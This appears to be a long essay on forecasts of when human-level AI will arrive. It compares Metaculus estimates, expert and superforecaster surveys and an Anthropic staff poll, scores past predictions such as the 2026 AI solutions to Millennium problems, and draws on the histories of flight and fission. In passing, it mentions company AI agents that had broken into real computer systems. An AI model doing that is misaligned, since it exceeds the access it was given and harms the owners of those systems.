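The largest drop is on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. Its estimate for the first general AI system fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in 2026. Grace and colleagues report that it was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. A listing from early 2026, copied by the Longterm Wiki, gives August 2032 as the estimate from about 1,800 forecasters, so the date had moved slightly later since early 2025.

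Metaculus has a separate question about a "weakly general" system, which has to meet an easier standard. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an estimate of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. By July 2026 the estimate was September 2027, which shows that crowds can also move their dates too early.

Forecasters on Metaculus follow AI news closely and can respond to it within hours, while surveys are run only every few years. But forecasters decide for themselves whether to take part, and the group in 2026 is not entirely the same as in 2020. Some of the fall could come from newcomers who expect earlier dates. We can't tell how much comes from people changing their minds without tracking individual forecasters.

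Self-selection probably also affects the survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In the project's 2025 survey, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The project is known for a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and people who find that plausible are more likely to follow its work and take its survey.

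### Inside an AI company and outside it

In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. In September another poll found that 44% of the public expected this, a rise too large for sampling error alone to explain.

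Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of Americans said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

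The groups disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, so the staff's greater knowledge of what it can do now is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The staff may have better evidence about the rate of improvement, since they can see unreleased models and how each one improves on the last. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that they also have larger budgets for using AI, while more of the public do physical or service work. The median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030.

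The employees polled also have reasons to be biased. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and their employer's value depends on other people expecting it too. The poll can't separate these explanations. It does show that the people building the technology predict rapid progress in an internal poll as well as in public, which suggests they believe it.

Neither poll gives a date for human-level AI, since a system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a hotel.

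### Has everyone's timeline collapsed?

| Who | When they answered | Level of AI | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | HLMI, including physical tasks | 2047 |
| AI authors | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Mainly non-physical jobs, up to 5 times human cost | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if this century |
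| Metaculus | Early 2026 | Four tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project survey | 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |

Ranking these groups by optimism would be a mistake because they answered at different times and about different kinds of AI, and two of the dates assume that AGI arrives this century. HLMI has to do physical work and cost less than people, while the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person.

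The panel's median date was 2050, and later still without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Yet its AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, and its members answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. If all informed people had moved their dates much earlier since 2023, the panel's median should have been well before 2047. So a large group of informed people still had a middle date decades away in the spring of 2026. This doesn't show that AI researchers moved their dates back, because the panel consists of different people, including economists and policy researchers. Company leaders were far more confident. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

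The panel's members answered in the spring, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so some would probably give earlier dates now. The median expert had also badly underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so good short-term forecasters don't necessarily expect it sooner.

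The middle of the panel's range supports the view that human-level AI is decades away, but the same experts gave AGI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039.

### What researchers say about risk and safety

The 2023 survey also asked how soon machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that they would exist within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

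Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Across all respondents, the median probability of such outcomes was 5%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so researchers did not become more pessimistic as they came to expect HLMI sooner.

The answers about extinction are at least as unreliable as the dates. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely.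 Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

Members of the public can be far more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a study in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

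The answers also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the 2023 survey, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

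In 2023, 70% of researchers said society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016, and only 8% wanted less. Adding work on bias to the examples of safety research made no significant difference to the answers. Most of these researchers evidently don't see a middle date of 2047 as a reason to delay safety work.

They were less sure that the control problem in particular should take priority. After reading Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Some may have doubted that anyone could make progress on it yet. They answered in 2023,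 before researchers could study company agents that had broken into real computer systems.

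## How past AI forecasts compare with what happened

The surveys' dates deserve more weight if similar forecasts have been accurate in the past. The fairest way to check is to use forecasts that stated in advance a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Few AI forecasts meet that standard, and most of those that do are about specific tests and tasks.

### The 2022 tournament

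In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions whose outcomes became known.

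Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and language models scored higher than most participants expected on three standard tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to each outcome.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
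|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, both much worse than if they had said 50%.

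The two groups look about equally bad on squared error, but the specialists gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6% versus 2.3%). Someone who was undecided about which group better understood progress in AI mathematics should now put about 79% on the specialists. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that is far too strong, because the faster-than-expected improvement of language models probably explains all four results.

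The specialists' advantage also disappears outside AI. Over all the resolved questions, specialists working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the specialists did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. They may have done better on AI because they were generally more optimistic about their own fields, rather than because they knew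 something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, but there are too few outcomes to tell.

Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

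The people who did best on these questions disagree about the long run, so others cannot simply defer to them. The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly moved either side. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when nobody can check the forecast soon.

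### A mathematics problem expected in 2050

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about 39 specific tasks as well as human-level AI. One task was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by 2023. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing the task by 2050, a later date than for any of the other 38 tasks.

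In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on November 20 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, and that Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Groups that maintain the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the Riemann proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people had solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September.

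Whether a result meets the survey's definition depends on how much people helped. The Riemann proof probably doesn't meet it. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the general approach, although Claude far outpaced him towards the end. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a better candidate. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

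The dispute matters for assigning credit but not much for judging the forecast. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Even on Buckmaster's account, it would be hard to argue that the task was still infeasible at the end of 2026. Researchers had expected it to become feasible in 27 years, but it took about three.

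Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing the mathematics task by 2050, which left some chance of it happening by 2026, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. The order they predicted is harder to defend. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) three years before the mathematics task, but AI solved the famous problem while it still couldn't do many ordinary physical jobs.

Some forecasts in the 2022 survey may also have been too late. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* complained that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT reached some of them a few months later and at least one had already been reached. That may be too harsh, since the milestones often have strict wording. For example, a history essay had to earn high grades and also get past plagiarism detectors. Forecasts have erred in both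 directions. In the years after the 2016 survey, AI advanced faster than respondents expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics.

### The same question two years later

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a similar question for *Wave 2* (2025), estimating the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The table compares the median expert's forecast with that of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel's research. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

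| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Mayland gave a probability near zero for 2027 because of the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes it as solved, and the institute requires publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland's squared error will then be 0.0004, against 0.01 for the median expert. Both are excellent scores, even though AI had done the mathematics by 2026.

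The outcome of the 2030 question is uncertain for the same reason. If the institute accepts one of the solutions by then, the median expert's error will be 0.64 and Mayland's 0.36. But the institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. A similar delay would last until 2033, so the median expert's error would be 0.04 and Mayland's 0.16. It is also unclear how the institute will treat AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

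The panelists' written reasons are more informative than these scores will be. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months after Hassabis's statement and 15 months after the president's. Hassabis was much closer on the date, although he had a commercial interest and named the wrong company.

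Many of the doubters thought that a Millennium problem would require deep new concepts and that current AI could only recombine known techniques. The evidence so far is mixed. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis relied on many ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression was that the full proof was quite different. It seems that either AI produced the new concepts the doubters considered necessary, or they overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine that could combine known techniques.

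Open forecasting sites did somewhat better than the 2023 survey but still expected a longer wait. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), from before the 2026 results, has a median of December 2035. Only 17 people contributed, and the question requires AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. On another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance. That was a respectable forecast, with a squared error of 0.38 if the answer turns out to be yes.

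Forecasters may also have been slow to respond to new evidence. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. If so, they had barely reacted to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and its proof of the weaker Riemann result, which were both already public.

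### Forecasts a few months ahead

Even short-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the expert panel predicted the longest *time horizon* any AI system would reach by the end of the year. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

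On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, which are not directly comparable with the forecasts. In METR's earlier work, horizons at 80% success were usually about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which would imply an 80% horizon of more than five hours here. On that rough estimate, all three groups underestimated progress over the eight months, though they were right that the horizon would at least roughly double.

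### Go

Go is the best-known case of an AI milestone that came earlier than forecast. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. For Wired's *The Mystery of Go*, Levinovitz (2014) asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. Coulom said he didn't like making predictions but guessed maybe ten years. In March 2016, less than two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

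Coulom's forecast was wrong even though he knew the subject as well as anyone. AlphaGo combined the search methods he had helped develop with large neural networks, and a wealthy company put far more computing power into the problem than hobbyists and academics had. A forecaster who extrapolated from the existing programs would have missed both changes.

AlphaGo learned from far more games than people do. Grace and colleagues estimate that it had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Their surveys therefore include a harder milestone, beating the best players after no more practice than those players have had. In 2014, computers were nowhere near learning Go as efficiently as people, but that was a poor reason to expect a long wait for a computer that could win.

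### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made several of the field's most famous errors by predicting advances too early. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be able within twenty years to do "any work a man can do". That is close to the modern definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and machines still could not do it in 2026, more than forty years after his deadline.

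Darrach (1970), in Life magazine's *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The prediction appears in nearly every list of failed AI forecasts, often without his denial.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AI has become very useful for that task, but radiologists also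 examine patients, talk to other doctors and decide what an ambiguous image means for treatment, so a system that reads scans well doesn't replace them.

Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. No system had surpassed the best people in all areas by either deadline, although by late 2026 AI was outperforming leading mathematicians at parts of their work. Musk, like Hassabis, had an AI company to promote. Since Hassabis's forecast was accurate and Musk's was not, a commercial interest alone seems a poor guide to whether an executive is wrong. Hassabis had better evidence because he was talking about a specific project that his own staff were working on.

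### The "always 20 years away" pattern

People often say that human-level AI has always been 20 years away. The usual source is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to attract interest but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster accountable.

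The study also concluded that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. Katja Grace later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The published data didn't record who was an expert. The 15-to-25-year pattern doesn't depend on that error, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The dataset also has other weaknesses. It consists of public statements that people happened to collect, so it probably over-represents those with something striking to say. The statements refer to different levels of AI, and someone had to turn vague remarks into single dates.

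The surveys don't fit the pattern very well either. The median forecast was 50 years away in 1972, about 27 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 45 in 2016 and 24 in 2023. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never", according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

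It can be reasonable to keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. If it had the same chance of arriving every year, the correct forecast would stay the same until it arrived. Suppose the right forecast since 1966 had been an even chance within 20 years. The chance of reaching 2026, three 20-year periods later, without human-level AI would then have been ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The long wait is therefore some evidence, though not overwhelming, that the early forecasts were too confident, but it has little bearing on a forecast based on what AI can do in 2026.

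### From benchmarks to human-level AI

| Prediction | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Machines do any human work (Simon, 1965) | By 1985 | Not by 2026 |
| Average human intelligence (attributed to Minsky, 1970) | 1973–1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Computer beats top Go player (Coulom, 2014) | About 2024 | 2016 |
| AI better than radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Only at some image analysis |
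| AI solves a famous open problem (researchers, 2023) | 2050 | 2026 |
| AI smarter than the smartest person (Musk, 2024) | 2025 or early 2026 | Not across the board |

Recent forecasts have tended to give dates that were too late for single tasks with a clear test, and too early for whole jobs or general intelligence. Chess is an exception, and there are too few cases to establish a rule. A plausible reason for the pattern is that AI needs only one method that works to win a game or prove a theorem, but must handle even the hardest essential part of a job to take it over. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the extreme case because it requires AI to do every task.

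Past forecasts look too early partly because the later ones can't be proven wrong yet. Suppose 100 people in 1970 had each predicted a different year for human-level AI, from 1971 to 2070. By the end of 2026, 56 of them would have been wrong, all by being too early. Nobody could yet have shown that any of the others was too late. The list of failures would be the same whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or in 2070. So the failed predictions of Simon and Minsky are good evidence against confidence in early dates, but they can't show that forecasters as a group lean early. The Dartmouth voters who said "more than 50 years" will be wrong only if human-level AI arrives before 2056.

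Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because news reports mostly cover the tests that AI passes unexpectedly early rather than those it keeps failing. The tournament is valuable because its organisers chose the questions before they knew the answers.

The errors in the benchmark forecasts don't apply in full to the forecasts for human-level AI. The survey's mathematics task took about a ninth of the expected time, but dividing the same survey's 24-year forecast for HLMI by nine gives the middle of 2026, which passed without HLMI. The errors may still apply in part, because mathematics and software are a large share of AI research, and systems good at both could speed up work on everything else. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skills behind the Riemann proof don't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still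 struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The only forecasts of human-level AI that have resolved are those whose dates passed without it. No forecaster can yet have been proved right about when it will arrive, so the best record anyone can have on the question is not having been wrong so far.

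The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will provide one small test of the two groups. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. Otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence about which group to trust.

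## What flight and fission show about "it is decades away"

No forecast of human-level AI has come true yet, so people also argue from older technologies. They most often cite the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction, because some of the people who built them had said shortly beforehand that success was far off. The argument is that if the builders couldn't tell how close they were, an AI researcher's "decades away" may be worth very little. Some of the quotations behind this argument are much better documented than others, and several look less foolish in context.

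### Wilbur Wright in 1901

Wilbur Wright confessed in Paris on November 5, 1908, that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men "would not fly for 50 years" (Aviation Quotations). The brothers made their first powered flight on December 17, 1903 (FAA, *A Legacy of Greatness*).

The speech is well documented, but Wilbur was recalling the number seven years later. On another occasion he recalled predicting that people would fly, though not in his or Orville's lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". The versions agree only that Wilbur was discouraged, and he had reason to be, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they had expected from the published tables. A year earlier he had been more hopeful, and wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (Today in Science History's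 *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*).

The brothers' prospects changed in the autumn of 1901, when they built a small wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes in it and replaced the published figures with their own. Fifty years may have been a fair guess for someone who had to keep designing from the old figures.

Outsiders made worse predictions. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* describes an editorial that the newspaper ran 69 days before the first flight. The editorial survives, so the mistake is beyond dispute.

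### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". The word appeared in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) on September 13. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal Nature, gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine".

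The reports differ on how far ahead Rutherford was looking. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. The London Times' wording, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), also concerns a particular process, firing protons at atoms. But according to a 1939 biography, he added that people were not likely "ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

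He was right about the process. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms with protons in 1932. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he suggested to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear transformations might someday matter for defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. Fission later provided a way to do that. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford's public denials were meant to postpone a dreadful weapon. That is conjecture,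 but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's "moonshine" remark wasn't an honest forecast.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he thought of a chain reaction while crossing Southampton Row. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep reacting. The street-crossing story depends on his memory, and historians dispute its timing, but his 1934 patent application is firmer evidence that he had the idea early.

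The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Nuclear Secrecy that the idea in that patent was good but the details were wrong. Szilard had no element that would work. He proposed a reaction between carbon and beryllium that relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable for physicists to dismiss the scheme before they knew about fission.

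Szilard himself eventually gave up on the chain reaction. On December 21, 1938, after his experiments with indium had failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, the first clear evidence that uranium atoms were splitting. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram on January 26. The editors of his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* give both dates from the correspondence. This seldom-quoted episode is better evidence than Wilbur's fifty years, because the man who had believed in the chain reaction longest abandoned it in the same month that others discovered what he had been missing.

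### Fermi's ten per cent

Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University when news of fission arrived. Around the start of February 1939, Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to persuade Fermi to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

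All of this comes from Szilard, who recorded his memories about twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions were real. In Szilard's own account, Rabi's request to Fermi was about secrecy, so Fermi's "Nuts!" may have been partly a reply to that.

Yudkowsky had already used the story in a 2017 essay, where he described Fermi's ten per cent as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. According to the essay, Fermi also said a year later that nuclear power was probably fifty years off, but Yudkowsky admits he didn't keep the citation. That remark shouldn't count as evidence until someone finds a source for it.

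Fermi's doubts did not last long. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) cites a news release of February 24, 1939, in which Fermi said there was certainly a possibility of a chain reaction. On March 3 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi soon detected them in his own experiment.

Money and priorities account for much of the remaining wait. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The group was waiting for $6,000 from the government, and Fermi had become interested in cosmic rays. Fermi's team started the first working pile in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A forecaster in early 1939 would have had to predict a world war and the American government's response to it to get that date right.

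The experts' doubts about a bomb were also more sensible than they now sound. In April 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would "take the entire efforts of a country". He meant this as a reason nobody would do it, but it describes fairly well what the United States went on to do. Weart thinks Bohr, Fermi and their French colleagues were right that a bomb was many years away if it had to contain tons of natural uranium, as physicists then assumed. A year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.

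### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 essay against people who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI was clearly close. He argues that they won't be able to tell when it is close.

His main historical claim is that not knowing how to do something, such as build a flying machine, feels much the same whether success is fifty years away or two. Experts who translate that feeling into "decades" may turn out to be right, but they would have felt the same if they were wrong. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty is a good example.

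The essay then distinguishes average knowledge from the best knowledge anyone has. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people are ready, while most forecasters know much less. In late 1942 a physicist outside Fermi's circle could easily have thought a chain reaction was fifty years off when the pile was already running. Secrecy made such mistakes more likely, because American physicists had been withholding their fission results since mid-1940.

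Research also gets easier as tools improve, but researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years ago the whole field could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five. The Wrights' wind tunnel made a similar difference to flight. A researcher who judges the distance to AGI by how hard it is to get anything working today will tend to overestimate it.

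This last step is weaker than it looks, because better tools make known tasks easier but don't guarantee a solution to a particular unsolved problem.

### The two-year question

Yudkowsky also doubts that most confident forecasters have any model of AI progress. He describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

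After a silence, two panelists answered. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panelist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in time. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

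Both answers seem to have held up. Programs reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, some months after the two years ended, and robots still couldn't reliably unload a dishwasher. Yudkowsky cares more about the silence, because anything impossible for the next ten years is also impossible for the next two. He thinks people confident about the longer period should have had answers ready.

But he asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which is much harder to name than just any impossible thing. A panelist could be quite sure that AI would not be running a hospital by 2019 without knowing which tasks between solving a pronoun puzzle and running a hospital would also be out of reach. The silence shows that the panel could not locate that limit, and perhaps that nobody wanted to be wrong in public. They may still have had grounds for thinking AGI was more than two years away.

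The question is still worth asking, because anyone can check the answers soon afterwards. People who expect AGI shortly should answer a matching one: what is the most impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years?

### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

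Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, and everyone else looks calm for the same reason. A fire alarm solves this by letting everyone know at once that they can leave without looking foolish, even though most alarms are false and an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

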